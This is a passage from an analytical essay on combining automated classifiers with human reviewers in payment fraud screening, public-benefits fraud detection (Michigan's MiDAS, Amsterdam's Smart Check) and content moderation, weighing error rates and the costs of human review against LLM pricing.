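These provisions are estimates of all losses, including disputes with merchants and overdrawn accounts, so they are only a rough measure of the losses Igor was built to stop. The prospectus also gives chargebacks by cause. Chargebacks for unauthorised card use fell from about 0.71% of all payments in 2000 to 0.20% in 2001, while those from merchant disputes rose slightly, from 0.40% to 0.48%. (Both figures are from before PayPal recovered any of the money, so they add up to more than the provisions.) The improvement was therefore concentrated in card theft, where PayPal had directed much of its effort.

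That is decent evidence that the effort worked. It is much weaker evidence that Igor helped, and weaker still that combining Igor with its investigators did, because so much else changed in the same months.

The most measurable change was in how people paid. PayPal persuaded customers to use their bank accounts instead of cards, which cut processing fees and reduced exposure to stolen card numbers. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, the share of payments funded by card fell from 74% to 57%. If losses had fallen in proportion to that share, the loss rate would have gone from 1.21% to 0.93%, so this shift could account for nearly half of the drop to 0.61%. It can't account for all of the improvement, because unauthorised chargebacks also fell as a share of card payments alone, from 1.04% in 2000 to 0.38% in 2001.

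PayPal also began making two small deposits in a new customer's bank account and asking for the exact amounts, to prove that the customer had access to it. Commoncog's *PayPal* describes another invention of the period, an early CAPTCHA, which made opening thousands of false accounts much harder by showing distorted text that people can read but programs can't. Neither measure involves a reviewer. Until June 2001, customers who had not verified a bank account could spend only $250 by card. PayPal then raised the limit to $1,000, and the overall loss rate rose from 0.33% to 0.45% in the next quarter. Growth in international customers, who could fund payments from outside PayPal only by card, may have contributed, but the increase suggests that an ordinary spending limit had also helped to reduce losses.

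Losses would probably have fallen somewhat after the attack of summer 2000 ended, even without new defences. Some thieves also seem to have gone elsewhere. Thiel said in the same Stanford talk that as the fraudsters got better through competing against PayPal, they wiped out its competitors. Driving thieves to a rival benefits the company that does it, but not cardholders in general.

Thiel credits Igor with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002, and contrasts it with a loss of $29.3 million a year earlier. This comparison overstates Igor's effect, because more than half of the earlier loss, $15.6 million, was an accounting charge for a merger, and new accounting rules eliminated that charge in 2002. PayPal's provision for fraud and disputes rose from $3.1 million to $6.9 million between the two quarters because it was handling far more payments. But the lower loss rate did matter.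 At the mid-2000 rate of 1.21%, the provision in early 2002 would have been about $18 million, which would have wiped out the small profit. PayPal needed a low loss rate to survive, whichever of its measures had produced it.

### The customers PayPal locked out

A company can reduce fraud to zero by refusing every payment, so a falling loss rate doesn't show whether screening is also blocking legitimate customers. According to an article quoted by Boing Boing in December 2001, early versions of PayPal's Igor software flagged too many accounts, leading employees to shut down many legitimate ones. Their owners couldn't send or receive money or reach the overwhelmed customer service department, so they complained to the local Better Business Bureau. PayPal later narrowed Igor to the most suspicious patterns and built up a centre in Omaha, Nebraska, whose staff could quickly unfreeze accounts.

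This system combined software with human review, but the employees who took the final step in closing those accounts did not prevent the mistakes. The article doesn't say how much time they had or what they could see, so they may have accepted the software's flags uncritically or had no other information. The narrower patterns eventually spared some customers the ordeal, and the extra staff shortened it for the rest.

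The problem continued after the early versions of PayPal's anti-fraud models. In February and March 2002, customers sued the company for freezing accounts that the models had flagged and for being slow to release the legitimate ones. PayPal settled the federal cases without admitting wrongdoing, according to Snopes. It later agreed to pay about $3.2 million to settle a similar case covering 2006 to 2015. According to Plaid, PayPal said such lockouts affected under 2% of accounts. With 170 million customers, even 1% would be 1.7 million people.

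Hui Wang, who led PayPal's risk research, later said in American Banker's *How PayPal is taking a chance on AI to fight fraud* that combining people and AI had halved the company's false-alarm rate. She gave the example of an account used from several countries in quick succession. This normally suggests theft, but the customer might be an airline pilot, and the locations of the customer's device could confirm visits to the airports. When investigators find a new pattern like this, engineers turn it into a check that the software can run in under a second. Wang said PayPal had not cut its fraud staff because the software freed them to look for new patterns.

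This role differs from judging flagged payments one by one, because a single discovery by an investigator can improve millions of later decisions. But PayPal itself is the source of the claim that false alarms halved, and it gives no starting rate and no comparison with better software alone.

PayPal's later loss rates don't establish whether combining software with human review works better than either alone. MIT Technology Review's *How PayPal Boosts Security with Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compares PayPal's fraud, at 0.32% of revenue, with a merchant average of 1.32%. But PayPal can see a customer's history across thousands of shops, which most merchants can't do, with or without reviewers. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at PayPal* reports that losses fell from 0.18% of payments in 2018 to 0.12% in 2020, but both the software and people's shopping habits changed a great deal over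 that period.

### Orders that online shops check by hand

An online shop usually has more time to screen an order than a payment company does. It can hold the order for an hour before packing it, phone the customer, or notice that a laptop is going to a freight depot. Many shops therefore use triage, with people checking the doubtful orders.

The best-known figures on manual review of online orders come from an annual survey by Visa and the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association. Visa sells fraud-screening software through its subsidiary Cybersource, so it has an interest in how merchants see the cost of manual review. Such surveys have generally found that merchants accept most of the orders they review, which software sellers often treat as a sign that the reviews were unnecessary.

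If reviewers accept 800 of 1,000 held orders, that 80% acceptance rate could come from a very valuable review team or a nearly useless one, depending on what the shop would have done without them. If it would have rejected all 1,000 orders, the reviewers saved 800 sales. If it would have accepted them all, the reviewers cancelled 200 orders, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how many were fraudulent.

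Shops can use their own records to check the orders that reviewers accepted. If reviewers accept 800 of 1,000 orders and 16 of those lead to fraud chargebacks, they were wrong on 2% of the orders they accepted. The shop can't tell how many of the 200 rejected orders were legitimate unless it ships a few of them at random. Surveys that cover only how many orders merchants review and accept don't provide this information, regardless of their size or who funds them.

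### Fraud analysts and the model's score

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software to banks and merchants, have tested how seeing a model's output affects analysts' decisions. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues gave professional fraud analysts real transactions with known outcomes. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation of which features had influenced the score. The researchers tried three popular methods of producing these explanations.

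Analysts were most accurate but slowest when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate. Adding explanations recovered some of the accuracy, but none of the three explanation methods restored it to the data-only level.

A score might do little good here because the payments that reach an analyst are mostly those on which the model is unsure. A score of 0.5 adds almost nothing to what the analyst already knows from receiving the case, but it may still discourage a careful look at the delivery address. This fits the laboratory finding that showing people evidence is a safer way to help them than showing them a verdict.

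The experiment involved only three analysts, so their individual habits could have influenced the result considerably. In a follow-up with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study in conditions closer to real work. Their measure of success included the money at stake in each transaction. A count of accuracy treats approving a fraudulent $2,000 order and approving a fraudulent $20 order as equal mistakes, although the merchant loses far more on the first. The follow-up reached very different conclusions from the first study and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

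Feedzai has also worked on which analyst should get which case. Standard learning-to-defer methods assign each case to either a classifier or a single reviewer who is always available, but a bank has a team of analysts with different strengths, each of whom can handle a limited number of cases a day.

Sending each case to the best available person can cause many more errors than necessary. Suppose Ana would err on 5% of cases like the first and 10% of cases like the second, while Ben would err on 8% and 40%, and each has time for one case. A system that assigns the first case first gives it to Ana, who is better at both, and leaves Ben with the second, for an expected 0.45 errors. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second reduces that to 0.18, because Ben is nearly as good as Ana on the first case but much worse on the second.

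Alves, Leitão and colleagues apply this idea to large batches in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to err on each case, then assigns the cases to minimize total expected cost within each analyst's workload limit. It can learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, the kind most banks have. In fraud scenarios with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods.

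The nine analysts were simulated. The researchers gave them varied error rates and biases, but simulated analysts don't get better at unfamiliar cases or grow bored with repetitive ones. An 8.4% saving would be worth having at a large bank, but a live trial would be needed to show whether it holds with real analysts.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In public benefits, a false positive can be far worse than a declined card. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraudulent claims. It searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported (Michigan Public, 2015). In 2014 the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

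Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the procedure from lawyers' accounts and court documents. After flagging someone, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox on the benefits website, which many recipients no longer had any reason to check. They had 10 days to answer, after which the system sent a letter telling them they had been charged with fraud. Once a 30-day appeal period ended, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. In most cases from 2013 to 2015, nobody at the agency reviewed anything at any stage.

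News reports usually compare two figures from different stages of the state's review: 93% of the automated findings were wrong, against 44% of those with some human involvement. The Associated Press (2017) printed the two together that May.

| Stage of the review | Findings by computer alone | Findings with staff involvement |
|---|---:|---:|
| First batch, late 2016 | 93% of 22,427 reversed | |
| Partial results, May 2017 | | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed |
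| Final results, August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The counts behind the 93% come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), which reports that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases were not fraud. The final row comes from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the first batch is part of that final total, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. The fair comparison is therefore 85% with 44%. Accounts that apply the 93% to the whole period, such as University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), overstate the error rate.

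These figures are better evidence than the reversal rates that platforms publish, because the state rechecked findings that people had not appealed. People were included even if they never noticed the mailbox or found a lawyer. The table excludes the 4,955 cases that had already gone to appeal.

Human involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases staff handled, because the agency did not choose those cases at random. MiDAS started every case and referred some to an investigator, and the state's announcements don't say on what basis. If it referred the more serious or better-documented suspicions, those findings would have held up more often even if the investigators had signed them without any review.

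The two groups also differed in how much the agency knew. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who reply can explain a mismatch, an opportunity that innocent people who never saw the questionnaire didn't have. Some of the apparent benefit of investigators may therefore have come from getting claimants' answers. A better-designed automated system could also have obtained some of those answers, for example by sending the questions by post.

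The reasons for the reversals are the most revealing part of the record. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists them for the first 6,872 findings with staff involvement that the state overturned:

- In 72%, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.
- In 15%, it managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.
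- In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and was already on file.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

Someone who earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks has done nothing wrong. But averaging spreads the wages evenly, to $600 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person seems to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

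Staff were involved in every one of these cases, but the faulty averages still went through about 4,900 times. The most likely explanation is that averaging was the agency's accepted practice, so an investigator who followed the rules would reach the same answer as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake only with better information or a better rule. A similar problem occurred in content moderation with the Colombian police cartoon, where the matching software worked correctly but the entry in the image bank was wrong.

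Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may have committed fraud that the state could no longer prove. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Across all the reversals, the state concluded in most cases that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to deceive. MiDAS may have been fairly good at spotting overpayments. The agency's mistake was to treat an overpayment as proof of dishonesty, because a mismatch between two databases doesn't show intent.

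MiDAS may have increased the genuine fraud that Michigan found. The state upheld about 18,700 findings from 22 months, or roughly 10,000 a year, compared with an earlier average of at most about 5,000 a year. However, part of the increase came from a backlog, because MiDAS was also working through old cases, some dating back to 2007 according to Government Technology. Nobody has reported how much fraud it missed. The software could have been useful if the state had used it only to suggest cases for a proper investigation.

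Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud decision in Michigan, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a later settlement provided another $20 million. There is no published error rate for the staff's decisions, so the comparison is incomplete. Administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers every kind of appeal, and the judges often had evidence that the agency had never seen.

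### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Unlike Michigan, which discovered its error rate after the damage, Amsterdam tried to measure one first. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications and flagged some for an investigator to examine more closely. It was never supposed to reject anyone by itself. The city consulted outside experts, left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs, and reweighted the training data after tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants too often.

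In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on live applications for about three months, alongside caseworkers who selected applications in the usual way. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the model flagged more applications than the caseworkers did but was no better at picking those that deserved investigation. The bias that the city had corrected in the old data also reappeared in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. The city abandoned the project after the trial.

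The pilot showed that the model should not take over the caseworkers' job of choosing whom to investigate, but it was less informative about combining the two. If the model and the caseworkers had found different problem cases, investigating only the applications that both had flagged might have spared many honest applicants, while investigating those that either had flagged might have caught more errors. The overall performance of each doesn't show which of these would have happened.

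Investigators also looked closely only at applications that the model or a caseworker had flagged. Applications that neither flagged went through, so the pilot's data could be used to compare how often each raised a false alarm, but not how many cases each missed. Cardholders report charges they don't recognize, but welfare has no equivalent source of reports. To estimate the missed cases, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applicants whom nobody suspected, which is hard to justify to them.

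## What human review costs and what it saves

Reviewers who reduce errors can still cost more than they save. Under the escalation rule, a review has to prevent more expected harm than it costs. Whether it does depends on the cost of a reviewer's time and the harm a mistake causes, including harm to people the company never compensates.

### The price of a decision

Platforms rarely publish what they pay per review. As a rough stand-in, Thomas and colleagues used a data-labelling service's price of $0.08 per item. That is plausible for short posts. Snapchat's moderators took about 18 seconds per post in the experiment described earlier, or about 200 decisions an hour, which at $0.08 each comes to $16 an hour.

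LLM companies charge by the token. The model costs in the table are based on OpenAI's prices from late September 2026 for a model that reads a 2,000-token policy and a 100-token comment, then writes a 200-token reply.

| Who decides | Item | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models | Comment | $0.0003 |
| GPT-6 Sol, the mid-range model | Comment | $0.006 |
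| GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive | Comment | $0.03 |
| Reviewer, at the labelling service's price | Short item | $0.08 |
| Reviewer, from Zefr's figures (below) | Up to a minute of video | $0.65 |

A human review at $0.08 costs about 260 times as much as a review by Luna. Astra can cost more than the human review if its reasoning is long, since 2,000 output tokens would bring its price to about $0.12.

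This change is recent. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Meta respectively, wrote in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024) that LLMs "cost too much per inference" and were too slow for real-time moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Luna's predecessor by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). GPT-6 Luna costs half that. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

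AI model prices don't always fall, though. Google Cloud charges $0.075 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model, and $0.30 for version 3.5.

Anthropic's example is a platform with a billion posts a month, each 100 characters long. It estimates 28.6 billion tokens of input and 1.5 billion of output, which would cost about $3,600 at Luna's prices. Sending a 2,000-token policy with each post would add $200,000, or $20,000 at the discount OpenAI gives for text it has recently processed. Having people review every post at $0.08 each would cost $80 million. In a hybrid, nearly all the money therefore goes to reviewers. With the model that costs $0.0003 a post and reviewers at $0.08, a platform spends more on reviewers than on the model once it escalates more than about one post in 260.

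### Reviewers and models on the same videos

The most direct comparison of price and accuracy comes from Zefr, a company that tells advertisers which videos are suitable to advertise beside. Zefr sells both AI classification and human review, so it has an interest in showing that customers need both. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social media videos in a dozen languages. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers and models judged at most the first minute of each video.

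The last column of the table estimates errors from the published precision and recall.

| | Precision | Recall | Total cost | Errors in 1,500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 | about 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | $28 | about 160 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 | about 170 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 85% | $25 | about 180 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 | about 180 |
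| Llama 3.2 11B | 87% | 86% | $459 | about 220 |

The sixth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $28 and did about as well as the newer Gemini models. Reviewers cost $946 more than Flash-Lite and made about 117 fewer errors, so each error avoided cost about $8. An advertiser who would pay more than $8 to keep a whisky advertisement off a children's video should prefer reviewers to Flash-Lite.

The reviewers' scores probably overstate their accuracy. A senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions, but the rest of their labels were assumed to be correct when the models were scored. One video featured Dexter, a fictional serial killer. All six models correctly classified it under death and injury, but the reviewer did not, and the senior colleague corrected the label. If the video had not been in the checked sample, every model would have been marked wrong.

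The models also made mistakes that few people would make. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

The models cost more than they needed to. A minute of video uses about 15,500 tokens at Google Cloud's token rate for Gemini 2.0, but Flash-Lite's bill works out to 528,000 video tokens per video. The researchers must have sent each video at least 30 times, presumably once for each yes-or-no question. Asking all the questions at once would have cut the bill from $28 to about $1, although combining policies in one prompt lowered accuracy in Google's study.

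Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a filter before human review but did not test it. By their figures, if reviewers saw only the 960 or so videos that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged, the total cost would fall from $974 to about $680. The hybrid would make about 45 errors, provided reviewers did as well on those videos as on the rest. Reviewers alone made about 40, so there would be no synergy, but the hybrid would cost 30% less for almost the same accuracy. More than half of the videos in the study were risky. In a queue where only one in ten was, the same filter would save nearly two-thirds of the cost.

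### Predicting when the model is wrong

A filter of this kind sends every flagged video to a person, even those the model has clearly got right. *LLM Performance Predictors*, by Or Bachar and colleagues, most of them at Zefr, describes a method meant to send people only the model's likely errors.

The language model answers each question with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if it lacks evidence and 3 if the policy is unclear. A much simpler statistical model, the error predictor, then estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, based on the probabilities the language model gave to the possible digits, the confidence it reported, and whether it answered 2 or 3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the item goes to a reviewer. A senior reviewer can look for the evidence missing from items marked 2, but reviewing items marked 3 won't fix an unclear policy, which needs to be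 rewritten.

The researchers trained the predictor on about 3,500 labelled examples from an OpenAI dataset of English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They tested it on about 900 more, including 150 that the language model had got wrong. With GPT-4o mini, the best simple confidence rule escalated 331 items at a reported cost of $132, while the predictor escalated 148 at a cost of $38. Escalating nothing cost $127, so by the paper's own figures the simple rule was worse than having no reviewers.

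On Zefr's videos, the predictor reduced GPT-4o mini's cost from $37 to $22, but for three of the nine models it only matched the best simple rule or did slightly worse. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, using the predictor cost $45, compared with $42 for never escalating.

### Counting a caught error once

The $38 is not comparable with the $127. With $c_{\text{mis}}$ as the cost of an error and $c_{\text{rev}}$ as the cost of a review, the paper's formula is

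$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,(\text{missed errors}) + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,(\text{caught errors}) + c_{\text{rev}}\,(\text{needless escalations}).$$

The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice when its result is compared with the $127 cost of never escalating. The first term already leaves out caught errors, and the second term then subtracts $c_{\text{mis}}$ for each one again. The $127 is 150 errors at about $0.85 each, with nothing subtracted.

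Plain accounting counts the cost of each review and each missed error once. The paper doesn't report how many errors each rule caught, but its F1 scores and escalation counts imply that the predictor caught 105 and the simple rule 117. The recalculated figures in the table use these inferred counts and the paper's assumptions that reviewers are always right and that a review costs about $0.54, or 0.64 times as much as an error. The last two columns show the same decisions with a higher cost per error.

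| | Reviews | Errors missed | Published cost | Recalculated cost | If an error costs 5 reviews | If an error costs 20 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never escalate | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 | $406 | $1,626 |
| Best simple rule | 331 | 33 | $132 | $207 | $269 | $537 |
| Error predictor | 148 | 45 | $38 | $118 | $202 | $568 |
| Review everything | about 900 | 0 | not given | $488 | $488 | $488 |

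The predictor still beats the simple rule by about $90, but its advantage over having no reviewers shrinks from $89 to $9, which is too small to rely on. With the reconstructed counts, the paper's formula gives about $29 and $108 instead of the published $38 and $132, so the researchers' inputs must have differed a little from the ones they describe.

At these prices, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. The share was 71% for the predictor with GPT-4o mini and 35% for the simple rule. By the same calculation, the predictor exceeded 64% with only two of the seven language models tested on text and none of the nine tested on video. That threshold would probably be harder to reach in live queues, because the researchers balanced their data by removing many correct answers, each of which might have been escalated needlessly.

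Reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they had made mistakes on more than about 7% of the 148 escalated items, which are presumably among the hardest, using GPT-4o mini alone would have been cheaper.

The researchers used the same formula to set the threshold, which may be part of the problem. The formula counts a caught error twice, so it favors escalating an answer once it is 32% likely to be wrong. A predictor tuned on costs without this double counting would escalate less and might save more than $9.

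The price of an error matters more than any of these factors. Bachar and colleagues estimated it at less than the price of two reviews, based on the customers a company loses through undetected mistakes. When an error costs as much as five reviews, both kinds of escalation are clearly better than none. When it costs as much as 20, reviewing everything is cheapest only under the calculation's assumption that reviewers are perfect. If they erred on 5% of items, reviewing everything would cost about $975, and the predictor would be cheapest at about $650.

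The paper reports that changing the price of a review does not alter its rankings, but its check of this is hard to believe. If the decisions stay the same, GPT-4o mini's cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive, yet it falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178.

### What the work does to reviewers

None of these figures includes harm to the reviewers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that 28.7% of surveyed moderators had daily exposure to material they found distressing. This group scored significantly higher for psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma) than moderators who saw such material less often. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it more rarely, so daily exposure may be the main danger. But moderators judged for themselves what was distressing,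 and people who were already struggling may have reported more of it.

Moderators have reported symptoms including anxiety, depression and intrusive memories, according to *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). Employers can make images less vivid, or pay for support such as the resilience programme followed for 18 months in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Support costs little compared with the harm it addresses, since an hour of it in a 40-hour week raises the cost of each decision by less than 3%.

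Companies sometimes pay for the harm afterwards. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, who said the work had damaged their mental health. That is roughly $4,600 each before legal fees, or little more than a cent per decision when spread over a year of full-time work at 200 decisions an hour. But this is only the cost to Facebook. Someone who develops a lasting disorder may lose far more than $4,600 in earnings alone, and moderators, their families and public health services bear the difference.

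Automation reduces the harm to reviewers only if it removes violating posts from their queue. The filter that could have removed 41.5% of Google's queue took out mostly acceptable posts, so a reviewer working the same hours would have seen about 60% more violations. If the company had cut staff instead, fewer people would have seen almost the same total number of violations. Letting software remove the clearest violations does spare reviewers, but then no reviewer would notice if someone was wrongly flagged.

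### Training, checking and waiting

Willner and Chakrabarti describe large teams of human labellers as complicated to set up, labour-intensive to train and slow to redirect when rules change. The company pays directly for this work. A model can follow a new policy as soon as it is written, although Willner and Chakrabarti found that policies for LLMs needed very careful drafting.

People also have to label the examples used to train a model. At $0.54 each, the 3,500 examples used to train the error predictor would cost about $1,900. If a company saves $9 per 900 items, it would have to process about 200,000 items to recover that cost, and it might need new labels whenever it changed its language model. A large platform processes 200,000 items in hours, but a small forum may never process that many.

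Checking a classifier costs more than training it. To measure an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, a company needs roughly 1,800 labelled items. Doing this for 20 policies in each of the EU's 24 official languages takes about 880,000 labels, which cost $470,000 at $0.54 each, every time the company repeats the measurement. Using a cheaper model doesn't reduce this cost, and the company can easily save the money by reporting a single average across all policies and languages instead.

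Delays in review also cost users money. Suppose a post has a 40% chance of being a scam that takes $2 an hour from the people who see it, and it waits five hours in the queue. The expected loss is $4, more than seven times the price of the review. If the platform hides the post during the wait, there is a 60% chance that an honest seller loses five hours of business. A company that counts only reviewers' wages ignores these losses and will hire too few reviewers.

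### What wrongful bans cost users

An advertiser can take its money elsewhere after too many mistakes, but someone who loses an account with ten years of photographs in it has little bargaining power. The company loses only the small amount it would have earned from that user, so estimating the cost of an error from lost customers leaves out almost all of the user's loss.

Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored about 860,000 of them after complaints. Having a person check every closure, at $0.54 each, would have cost about $59 million, or $68 per restored account. If reviewers had caught half of those mistakes, the cost would have been about $137 for each one caught.

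That is probably too much to spend on a teenager's spare account, but it could be less than one day's lost sales for a shop that takes its orders through Facebook. Most closed accounts are obvious fakes, so the company could review only old, active or commercial accounts and get most of the benefit for a small part of the $59 million. It has little financial reason to do so, because it would pay for the reviews while the shop would get most of the benefit. Compensation or fines for wrongful closures would change that incentive more than any fall in the price of AI.

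### When the model costs almost nothing

The escalation rule doesn't include the language model's price, so a human review is equally worth paying for whether the model's score cost $0.03 or $0.0003. At $0.0003 a decision, further price cuts save a platform almost nothing compared with what it spends on human reviewers.

Cheaper models matter mainly because a platform can buy a more accurate model for the same money, which leaves fewer errors for reviewers to catch. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. A platform can also send doubtful posts to a stronger model before a person sees them. A second opinion from GPT-6 Sol costs about $0.006, so it covers its cost if it correctly settles about one post in 13, even compared with the $0.08 reviewer. The posts that still reach people will then be harder and slower to judge,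 and will cost more to review than the averages above.

Low prices also let platforms scan posts that nobody has reported. In Anthropic's example, the model flags 3% of a billion posts a month, or 30 million. Reviewing them all at $0.08 each would cost $2.4 million, at least ten times the cost of the scan. If a company lets the model act on its flags without human review, the company saves the $2.4 million, but the model's mistakes harm the people whose acceptable posts are removed.
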